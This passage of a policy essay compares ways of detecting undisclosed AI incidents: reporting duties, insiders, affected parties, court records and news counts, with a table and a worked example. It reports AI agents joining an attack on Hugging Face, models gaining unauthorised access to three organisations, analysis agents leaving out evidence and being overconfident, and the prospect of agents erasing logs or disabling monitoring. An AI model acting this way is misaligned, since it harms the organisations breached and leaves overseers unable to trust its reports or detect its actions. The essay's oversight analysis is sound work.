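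The Hugging Face investigation shows why preserved data matters. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises a review by staff of Redwood Research and METR, two AI safety organisations. The reviewers examined about 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million other stored items, and estimated that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. They reached some of their main findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The AI agents that helped with the analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were overconfident. A language model used to sort alarms could fail in the same ways.

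OpenAI cooperated voluntarily. Under GovAI's proposals, a serious incident would trigger an independent investigation whether or not the developer agreed, and the relevant logs would still exist.

Safe harbours are meant to encourage honest reports. IAPS's 2024 proposal *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* would protect companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

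A rule that stopped regulators from using a company's own report against it would still let victims sue over the incident. Giving the company immunity for the incident would produce more reports but fewer lawsuits, making court records a less useful source.

### The case against broad duties

A broad reporting duty could produce more reports than anyone can read. The Observatory counted over 1,600 incidents in the first part of 2026 from posts on one social network, and most caused no significant harm. Developers' logs probably contain many more. Writing reports also takes time from the engineers who are trying to stop the problem.

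Arnold and Llerena would reduce this burden by asking for a short notice first and a full report after the emergency. Less urgent events could go into periodic summaries. This seems reasonable as long as the notice identifies the affected party, because they may need to act before the next summary is due.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. As Hoefer noted, plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a candid report too. A company that expects this may let its lawyers remove everything except the facts required on the form. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats voluntary information sharing and formal reporting as separate activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). One argument for keeping them separate is that engineers may warn another company more quickly and frankly if the warning isn't also a legal filing.

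The most troubling objection to making companies report the incidents they find is that it gives them a reason not to look. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records and disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. A developer that skipped such a review would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by doing them badly. The same reasoning supports minimum requirements for searches of old logs.

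### Which sources fail together

The table compares each source against the four states of an undisclosed incident. A post that no newspaper has covered belongs under (b) because it doesn't affect the article count.

| Source | (a) Nobody outside knows | (b) A third party knows | (c) In the news, developer unnamed | (d) Developer named but silent | Main reason it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
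| Article counts | No | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody has told the press |
| Users' posts | No | If the user posts evidence | May identify the product | May add evidence | Users don't notice or can't share |
| Affected parties | No | If they speak up | Logs may identify the developer | Logs may confirm the event | Victims don't notice or stay quiet |
| Insiders | If staff know | If staff know | Can name the developer | Can confirm the event | Staff don't know or fear retaliation |
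| Court records | No | If someone sues | Rarely, without a known defendant | Can force out internal records | Nobody sues, or the case settles |
| Broad reporting duty | If the developer knows | If the developer knows | Can tell a regulator who was responsible | Can tell a regulator what happened | The developer doesn't look or doesn't comply |

Combining two sources helps less than their separate records suggest if both miss incidents for the same reason. For example, insiders and a reporting duty both depend on what the developer has noticed. Lawsuits usually depend on a victim noticing the harm, and article counts depend on someone from another row of the table talking to a reporter.

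Reports from affected parties and a reporting duty for developers make a better pair, because they rely on separate logs, the victim's and the developer's. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach without help from Australia. Neither method would work if an agent erased its traces from both sets of logs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intentions, none of which involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence. However, an agent that succeeded in hiding its actions this way would be unlikely to appear on the list.

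Suppose there are 100 incidents. Developers notice 80 and report 60 to a regulator. Insiders reveal half of the 20 that developers noticed but did not report. Victims notice and report 30% of all incidents, regardless of what the developer knows.

| Sources in use | Incidents still hidden |
|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 40 |
| Reporting duty and insiders | 30 |
| Reporting duty and affected parties | 28 |
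| All three | 21 |

Insiders alone cannot reduce the total below 20, because developers failed to notice 20 of the incidents. Victims can reveal some of those. If journalists write only about incidents that one of these three sources has already revealed, adding an article count leaves the total at 21. The count would help only with incidents that reporters or outside researchers discovered themselves, such as the agents' activity on RubyGems.
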